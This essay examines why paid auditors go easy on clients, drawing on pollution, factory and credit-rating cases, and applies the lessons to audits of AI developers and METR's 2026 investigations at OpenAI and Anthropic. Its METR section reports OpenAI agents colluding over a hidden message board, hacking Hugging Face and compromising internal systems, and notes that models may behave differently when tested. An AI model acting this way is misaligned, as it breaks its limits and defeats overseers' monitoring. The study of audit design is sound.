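Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. The colleges found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges found, probably because inventing a number just under the limit was cheaper than taking a sample.

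| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the first two rows show that some remained. At least some of the drop came from firms changing how they reported, not just from more honest firms taking part. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and the same firm reported more pollution when the researchers had assigned it than when a plant had hired it.

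Higher pay does not explain the result either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit cost about 26,000 rupees more than the usual kind, but the fee under the new rules was only about 21,000 rupees higher. An honest audit was therefore slightly less profitable, on average, than a sham one had been under the old rules.

About six months after the last audits, a survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average readings were lower at the reformed plants by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution clearly fell, but the smaller fall in air pollution could have been chance. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine, because the plants had a record of violations.

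The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and many of their readings presumably stayed above the limit. It makes sense that these plants cut the most. The board saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so they had the most to fear from an honest report.

Every plant in the reformed group received all the reforms, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the earlier trend, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on each other. Plants could still shop for a friendly auditor if auditors were paid centrally but not randomly assigned, and they could still secretly pay a randomly assigned auditor if there were no back-checks.

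Someone also has to act on an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of these plants. An NGO cannot do that to an AI developer, so better audits will change a developer's behaviour only if customers, insurers or a government respond to them.

### Paying the auditor without choosing the auditor

Factory audits for clothing and toy brands allow a rougher test of who should pay, because the brand pays for some audits and the factory pays for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses records that one of the world's largest auditing companies provided on condition of anonymity. They cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and other violations of the brands' codes of conduct.

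Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain their results. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. When the factory or its agent paid, they recorded 8% fewer violations, or about 0.6 fewer per audit, than when the brand paid.

Several other characteristics of the audit team mattered about as much. Teams reported 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. All-female teams reported about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each additional in-house training course their best-trained member had taken, or roughly one more for every seven courses. A graduate degree made no detectable difference. Teams with longer-serving members reported more violations, but the gain shrank as tenure increased.

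These are correlations, and the violation counts are only as reliable as the auditors who made them. Still, the 8% gap looks small compared with the underreporting in Gujarat, where auditors under the old rules left out about two thirds of the readings that should have been over the limit. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had little chance to find a more lenient auditor.

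The comparison suggests that letting companies choose their auditor does more damage than having them pay for the audit, though the two settings differ too much to prove this. If so, a fund that AI developers pay into might work reasonably well, provided that no developer has a say in who audits it.

### Credit ratings and a dam in Brazil

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the big agencies charged the companies and banks whose bonds they graded. They gave top grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. The fees may have biased those grades, but some may also have been honest mistakes.

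Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help to separate these explanations. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks slice up and sell to investors. The agency's surveillance team judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had the knowledge to issue more accurate ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as the formula predicts when $V$ is larger.

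In 2008 the attorney general of New York, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. A bank could then no longer withhold the fee until it liked the grade. But it could still take its next deal to another agency, so the agreement protected the current fee without changing $V$, the value of future business. Charging investors instead has a different drawback: once a rating is public, investors who did not pay can use it too. The same would be true of a public audit of an AI model.

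In January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing about 270 people. The German certification company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable months earlier, while working for the dam's owner, the mining company Vale.

The collapse does not prove that the fee corrupted the certificate, because an engineer with no ties to Vale might also have misjudged the dam. But it illustrates how little the fear of discovery can do when disasters are rare. A dam that is too weak may stand for decades without anyone learning that its certificate was wrong, and when it does fail, the harm may be far more than the auditor can pay for. Someone who wrongly passes a dangerous AI model is in much the same position, because most such models may never cause a catastrophe. The Gujarat back-checks, by contrast, worked on pollution that anyone with the right equipment could measure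 a week later.

### What AI evaluators take from developers

Companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate pay for the audit themselves, as forest owners do for forest certification. Non-profit evaluators mostly try to avoid taking fees from the developers they assess. METR, for instance, is funded by donations, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it free access to their models.

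The largest known example of such free use dates from the summer of 2026, when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI paid no fee but supplied free API credits for running its models. The investigators used about $400,000 worth and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. Stan (2026) pointed out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the credits paid for a model from the same family as some of the attackers.

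An audit under Gujarat's new rules cost about $900, so the computing bill for this inquiry would have paid for more than 400 such audits. An NGO that refused free credits on principle would need a lot of money to run the same inquiry.

Credits are less corrupting than fees in one way, since an evaluator can't pay salaries with them. But an evaluator who needs credits to investigate a developer depends on that developer to provide them. In the formula, $V$ becomes the value of future access. METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing the report and in negotiating OpenAI's redactions, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

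OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, replying to METR's post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, thought this disqualified the report from being called independent. The commenter praised the investigators but argued that their future access and free credits depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill.

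Some evaluators depend less on developers than others. A staff member of Redwood Research, another non-profit, took part in the inquiry. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, wrote in another discussion that losing Redwood's official relationships with developers would be a pity but would not threaten its existence. An organisation with other work to do has a smaller $V$, so it can criticise developers more freely.

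None of this shows that METR softened a finding. METR disclosed the credits and its own mixed motives, so readers can at least judge for themselves. Such disclosure is unusual, and *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of how evaluators report their work, found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access.

Fortune reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of models with "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. Evaluators may have less reason to be grateful for access that every such developer is expected to provide, but much still depends on whether the developer picks which evaluators get it.

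The proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs) would bring fees back. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that under the main American proposals developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them. IVOs chosen this way would compete to please developers, although supporters expect competition to keep IVOs rigorous. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors facing more competition were more lenient.

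Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, concedes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than the mandatory kind it wants for catastrophic risks.

### A common pool, and the shortage of auditors

The remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment is to pay for audits from a fund and choose the auditors by lottery. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund under an independent non-profit, partly because many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies whose products they test.

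Pooling developers' payments for audits reduces each company's influence over the auditor. If six developers contribute equally, one that withdraws takes away a sixth of the money, whereas an auditor with a single client would lose all its funding if that client left. The six could still threaten to leave together, so a compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions.

The lottery is harder to copy for frontier models because so few people can audit them. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the sample in the first year, and more firms volunteered for the new scheme than it could use. Suppose only five organisations can competently test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. One has sold consulting to the developer, and another has just hired two of the developer's former employees. If those two are excluded, each of the other three will audit the developer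 about every third year, and everyone will know it. Even if the developer can't influence the draw, it can offer any of the three well-paid consulting work between audits.

The shortage also weakens punishment. If the scheme bans one of its five auditors for a false report, it loses a fifth of its capacity, so it will hesitate to ban anyone, and the auditors will know that. In the formula, $V$ rises again while $L$ shrinks. Back-checks need still more qualified people, unless a government laboratory provides them.

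Splitting the audit into two jobs would allow more organisations to enter the lottery. Shlegeris distinguishes producing facts, for example by running tests or trying to break into a company's systems, from analysing the evidence to judge how risky a developer is. He doubts that the same organisation should do both, because the skills are so different. More organisations can probably do one of these jobs well than both, so each job could have its own lottery with more candidates.

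Tests of AI models are also easier to back-check than measurements of factory waste water. Waste water changes from day to day, so when a back-checker's reading differs from the auditor's, it is hard to tell whether the auditor lied. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same tests on it. This works well for test scores, but less well for an auditor's opinion of how seriously managers take safety.

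### A federal clearinghouse

Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a version of the pool for the United States in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). Their clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. The government would oversee it directly.

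When there are few auditors, a clearinghouse that assigns them by judgement has an advantage over a lottery because it can match an auditor's skills to the model. But because the clearinghouse has this discretion, companies will lobby it to influence which auditor they get.

The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan. A developer that expects a bad report can stay out, and if enough of them do, the clearinghouse audits only the developers that least need it. The clearinghouse would also depend on its members for income, so it would have some incentive to please them, though a weaker one than an auditor paid directly by the developer it audits. Making membership a condition of selling to the government would help, as large buyers' purchasing rules helped fish certification.

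Garcia and Siegel Singh acknowledge that government oversight carries its own risk, because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and partisan influence on them has grown. They propose that Congress make sure agencies can still supervise private auditors. But if a government body decided who inspects which AI company, an administration might be tempted to use it to reward one company or punish another. A non-profit fund avoids that problem, though it can't compel anyone to join.

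### Compulsory insurance

The essay from AI Frontiers proposes a different solution, in which developers would have to buy liability insurance. An insurer has to pay when things go wrong, so it loses money if it underestimates a developer's risk. Suppose a careful developer causes $2 million of insured damage a year on average and a careless one $10 million. An insurer that mistakes the careless developer for a careful one, and charges it $2 million, loses $8 million a year on average. It loses this money whether or not anyone discovers the mistake, while an auditor who makes the same mistake suffers only if somebody finds out.

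*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of the Philadelphia Contributionship, America's first mutual fire insurer, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. The insurer encouraged builders to use brick, spread fire-prevention practices and improved firefighting equipment. Dattani and Kvist have a stake in the argument because they co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, the firm behind the AIUC-1 standard.

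Fires were common enough for insurers to learn from, but AI catastrophes are not. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how insurers have been writing AI exclusions into their policies. They lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large these are. Many losses could also occur at once, since a fault in one widely used model can hurt thousands of customers on the same day.

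Insurers also have limited capital. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and its insurer would go bankrupt after paying out $1 billion. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, so its incentive to check the model is about a fiftieth of what it should be.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for such losses, modelled on the Price–Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. That would make insurance easier to buy, but it would also pass the worst losses to taxpayers, and these are the losses that most worry people who want frontier AI audits. Insurance is therefore probably a better check on ordinary harms, such as a customer-service agent leaking personal data, than on catastrophic ones. CSIS also recommends licensing IVOs, presumably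 because insurers need somebody to inspect what they insure. Where insurance works, it gives auditors a client that wants to know about problems.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

The mildest remedy lets the client keep paying the auditor but restricts auditors in other ways. The United States did this for financial auditing in 2002, after Enron's collapse brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act set up a private oversight body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. It also limited the other services that auditors can sell to their clients. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the requirement. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed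 the incentives of third-party auditors.

AI doesn't have even these rules yet. In September 2026, the White House released an accord with several large AI companies that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess the companies' safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start work, explain their methods and undergo independent quality reviews. Her company sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that cheaper competitors can't meet, but she could still be right about the gap.

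Rules on auditor independence cost little and need no new institution, but the client still chooses the auditor. Gujarat certified its audit teams, limited repeat audits and threatened bans, yet auditors still invented pollution readings because nobody checked them. Strict rules, such as long cooling-off periods for people who have worked for a developer, also worsen the shortage of auditors.

### What an NGO can put in a contract

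An NGO that audits a developer by agreement can adopt some of these measures without waiting for a law. It can ask the developer to deposit a fixed fee with a third party before the work begins, and to sign a contract for several years that it can't cancel over an unwelcome finding. It can also insist that a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests.

In the example, a four-year contract delays the client's chance to retaliate against the auditor. If the auditor hopes for five more years of work after it ends, $V$ falls from $75,800 to about $51,800, which is still slightly more than the $50,000 expected cost of a false report. Repeat tests have a much larger effect. If they would expose any false report they covered, they raise the chance of discovery to at least 20% and the expected cost to at least $200,000. An NGO with a limited budget should therefore pay for the second team first.

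The developer has to accept these terms, however, and one that is hoping for a lenient audit will look elsewhere.

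## What auditors can see and detect

Even an auditor with no reason to be lenient can miss a hazard such as a locked fire exit. An audit's findings depend on which questions the auditor has to answer, what the firm lets the auditor see, and whether the auditor recognises a fault. The best-known failures happened in clothing factories, where auditors had only a few days to judge how a factory operates all year.

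### A few days in a factory

A social audit checks working conditions against a code of conduct, such as a clothing brand's own code or the SA8000 standard. The factory often knows the date, or at least the few weeks in which the auditors will come. A small team spends one or more days on site, depending on the size of the workforce.

The auditors meet the managers and walk through the workshops, looking at exits, extinguishers and machine guards. They read payroll sheets, time cards, permits and proof of workers' ages, and compare the records. They also interview a sample of workers, usually on the premises. Before leaving, they tell the managers what they found and set deadlines for repairs.

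A manager who knows the date of an audit can unlock the exits, send underage workers home and tell the others what to say. Some factories keep a second set of time cards that shows legal working hours. The tour doesn't include work that the factory has passed on to an unregistered workshop. Sexual harassment and threats against union organisers are especially hard to find, because they leave few records and the auditor depends on someone being willing to talk.

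Where the interviews take place can matter more than how many there are. Suppose every worker knows that their employer keeps a second set of time cards, and the auditor interviews 25 of them. On the premises, where a supervisor can see who goes in, each worker has a 2% chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.98^{25}$, or about 40%. Interviewing 50 workers there raises the chance to 64%. But if the auditor meets the same 25 at home, and each has a 10% chance of speaking up, the chance is 93%. These figures assume that the workers decide independently, which is optimistic if a manager has threatened all of them.

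### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. The factory mostly made jeans for KiK, a German discount retailer. Many workers could not get out because exits were locked and the windows had bars.

The Italian certification body RINA had issued the factory an SA8000 certificate only weeks earlier, based on an inspection by a local firm. Buyers in Europe therefore relied on RINA, which relied on the local firm, which relied on what its inspectors saw during their visit.

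SA8000 covers health and safety, so the fire exits were within the scope of the audit. Managers can unlock a door for the day of an inspection, but they can't easily hide bars on the windows. The inspectors either failed to notice the bars, did not understand the danger, or understood it and passed the factory anyway, which would be the leniency described in the previous section. An outsider who has only the certificate cannot tell which happened.

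A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson connected to an extortion demand, and in 2020 it sentenced two men to death. The finding does little to excuse the certificate, because fire exits are supposed to let people out however a fire starts.

### Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Savar, near Dhaka in Bangladesh, housed five clothing factories above a bank and shops. The owner had added upper floors without proper permission, and the factories had put heavy generators and sewing machines in a building meant for shops and offices. Cracks appeared on 23 April 2013. The bank and shops stayed closed the next day, but factory managers ordered their workers back in. The building collapsed that morning, killing more than 1,100 people.

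Auditors had visited at least two of the factories under the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a European programme for retailers and brands. The code covered issues such as wages, working hours and basic workplace safety. After the collapse, the initiative pointed out that its audits did not cover the building's structure.

That was accurate. An honest and competent auditor could have arrived unannounced, counted the fire extinguishers correctly and learned nothing about the pillars. But a shopper or a clothing brand's buyer who heard that a factory had passed a safety check would probably assume that someone had made sure the building was structurally sound. Engineers began checking the structure of Bangladeshi factories on a large scale only afterwards, under agreements such as the Bangladesh Accord.

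### Narrow scope, staged compliance and poor competence

The two disasters had different causes, and the remedy for one would not have prevented the other. A simple formula shows why. Let $s$ be the probability that a serious fault falls within the audit's scope, $v$ the probability that it is visible during the visit if it does, and $c$ the probability that the auditor recognises it if it is visible. The probability of catching the fault is then

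$$d = s \times v \times c$$

This is the same $d$ as in the first section, where in the example careful management was more profitable than cheating only if $d$ exceeded 0.4. If $s$ is 0.9, $v$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.8, then $d$ is 0.36, and cheating is more profitable. Unannounced visits that raise $v$ to 0.7 bring $d$ to about 0.50, which makes honesty more profitable. Perfect auditors would bring it only to 0.45 with $v$ still at 0.5.

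At Rana Plaza, $s$ was zero for the fault that killed people, so neither surprise visits nor better training for the same auditors could have helped. The remedy was to add a structural engineer and a new set of questions. At Ali Enterprises, the standard already covered fire safety. Unannounced visits would have helped if managers had unlocked the doors only for the inspection, and better training would have helped if the inspectors had not realised that the bars would trap workers in a fire. More generally, Short and colleagues found that audit teams with more training recorded more violations.

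Staged compliance is the hardest of the three to fix, because the firm can adapt. For example, a manager who expects unannounced visits can post a lookout at the gate. Auditors can respond by comparing records that a manager would struggle to falsify consistently. If a factory shipped 50,000 shirts in a month and its time cards show enough hours to sew only 30,000, either the cards are false or somebody else made the other 20,000.

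### How an accurate AI audit can mislead

An audit of an AI developer can be correct about everything it covers and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor may examine the best-known model while a riskier one is in use elsewhere, such as inside the company or at a particular customer. The tested model may later get new tools or looser filters. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window runs for hours as an agent with access to other software. A company may also protect its public product well but its internal computers badly, so that a thief can steal the model and run it without the safeguards.

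The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much an audit limited to released products could miss. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that carried out most of the attack was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public models would not have examined this prototype, much as the inspector at Rana Plaza checked the extinguishers on only one floor.

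Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Auditors can use hardware records much as factory auditors use shipping records. If a developer's chips did far more computation than its declared projects required, the auditor has a reason to ask about an undisclosed training run.

### Four levels of assurance

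Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word. The paper's forecasts of when each level would be feasible date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a claim it can support | What it can miss | Feasible when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Standard tests found no reliable help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Already |
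| AAL-2 | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; logs, decision records and staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Faults outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
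| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware at short notice, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit most resembles the short factory visit. The auditors test one system and read what the company gives them, including the company's signed statements about how it trained the model. They can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious conflict between the company's policies and its documents. They learn little about the rest of the company, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call this work an audit. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

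At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read records of past decisions and ask staff in several departments how releases happen in practice. They also check that the model they examine is the one customers use. This can expose sloppy work, or a company that published only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and AAL-1 as the minimum for the others.

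Even AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditors. An auditor could miss a training run that appears in none of the records the company hands over, much as a factory auditor could miss a second set of time cards. Only at AAL-3 would auditors expect to catch most deliberate concealment. They would follow training runs and releases as they happen, someone other than the developer would have to pay them, and an oversight body would receive their full reports. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for such cases, including a possible agreement between the United States and China.

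They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They stress that these are loose estimates. Even the highest figure would be small for a frontier developer. Companies are more likely to be reluctant because they fear leaks, since an auditor who can read the training records could take valuable secrets.

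Other industries have ways of dealing with that fear. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may read the confidential files while colleagues who make commercial decisions don't see them. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises, on computers that the developer monitors. The auditors need protection too, because a developer that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but by January 2026 they had used it only on small systems that no customer depended on.

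Two assessments by METR show how much of this developers allowed in 2026.

### METR at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research staff member under contract to METR carried out the investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

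The investigators initially had two days on site. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 agent records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in its drafts that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, some overlapping with the earlier set, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. METR says the extra visits substantially deepened its understanding. The first selection contained only about a fifth of the roughly 1,300 records the team eventually read.

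The investigators could also test whether the records were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. A missing record would point to a gap. This check, much like comparing shirts with time cards, let METR conclude that it had records of the vast majority of the relevant activity, without simply taking OpenAI's word for it.

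OpenAI had much more control over the questions. The agreement covered seven, including what instructions the agents had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. METR did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

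OpenAI also chose the period of the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded two problems it had disclosed publicly. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI gave reasons for its dates, and METR's records support the end date as the point when the attack on Hugging Face stopped. But readers also need to know what happened in the months before and the days after to judge how serious OpenAI's problem was.

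The investigators asked OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't run the prototype behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

OpenAI used its power to redact the published report and also limited it to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Outsiders know about these restrictions because OpenAI had agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work.

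According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI released its own 37-page report on the same day that the outside investigators released their 91-page report. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and its work did not include checking that report's claims, but readers could easily have taken the longer report as an endorsement of the shorter one. OpenAI had separately engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

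A commenter on the LessWrong post of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The commenter suggested a law requiring companies to accept this after serious incidents. Air crash investigators can choose to examine the weeks before a crash, while METR had to negotiate the dates it covered with the company it was investigating.

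### METR at Anthropic

METR's other assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build better models, a company's abilities could grow faster than outsiders expect, and safety work might not keep up. The evidence is almost entirely in internal records, so an outsider could hardly study this question without the company's help.

METR's staff worked on the assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR accepted no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*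 (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

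Readers can check little of the evidence that auditors see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

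The main figure left in public is a trend in benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst handles the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably doubt that the pace of progress had doubled. METR's team found the conclusion more convincing because of evidence it could not publish, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

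Anthropic said that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up. This is a stronger reason for secrecy than a factory would have for hiding its fire exits from auditors, because if very fast AI progress is dangerous, publishing details that speed it up would add to the danger. But the same details are also valuable trade secrets, and outsiders cannot tell whether safety or business explains a particular redaction. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and described the details as both commercially sensitive and useful to other labs.

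The access still revealed information that no outsider could have found. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

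In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company had. An auditor who compares the private and public versions of a document can catch this kind of gap even without permission to publish the private one.

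Someone other than the auditor could also read the removed evidence, as an oversight body would under AAL-3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that keeps making itself better), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all. He also relays a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would give elected officials the evidence without handing it to competitors.

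### Who decides what the auditor may see and publish

Anthropic announced different terms on 15 October, while the speed-up assessment was still under way. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and may demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified.

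| | OpenAI inquiry, August | Anthropic speed-up assessment, November | Anthropic's October terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates; the parties agreed on seven questions | The research speed-up, with METR in control of its methods | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Access | Data on request, six days on site | Internal data and interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | Offices, laptops and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff |
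| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | No veto; redactions only in preset categories |

The November assessment had begun two months before the announcement and still ran under the broader right to redact. If Anthropic applies the October terms to later reports, METR will be able to publish more, but how much more will depend heavily on the exact categories. A developer could use a broad reading of "model architecture" to redact much of what outsiders want to know about training.

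Employee-like access also helps auditors detect staged compliance. Visitors who come for two days see what the company has prepared for them, while evaluators who work in the office for months can overhear conversations, notice which meetings they aren't invited to, and ask an engineer over lunch why a test was late. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. However, evaluators who work alongside the staff for months may come to adopt their outlook.

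Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot send its inspectors away, because the law gives them access, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter in an audit alongside access.

METR's two assessments do not exactly match any one AAL. The work at Anthropic lasted months and drew on internal records and interviews, as AAL-2 requires. But METR examined only one question and did not run the unreleased models, so it could not repeat the company's tests on them. At OpenAI, METR had the agents' raw records but only six days on site. By December 2026, developers had therefore allowed substantial parts of AAL-2. AAL-3 requires the auditor to have authority to examine anything it wishes,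 which METR did not have in either assessment.

### What an NGO can establish without access

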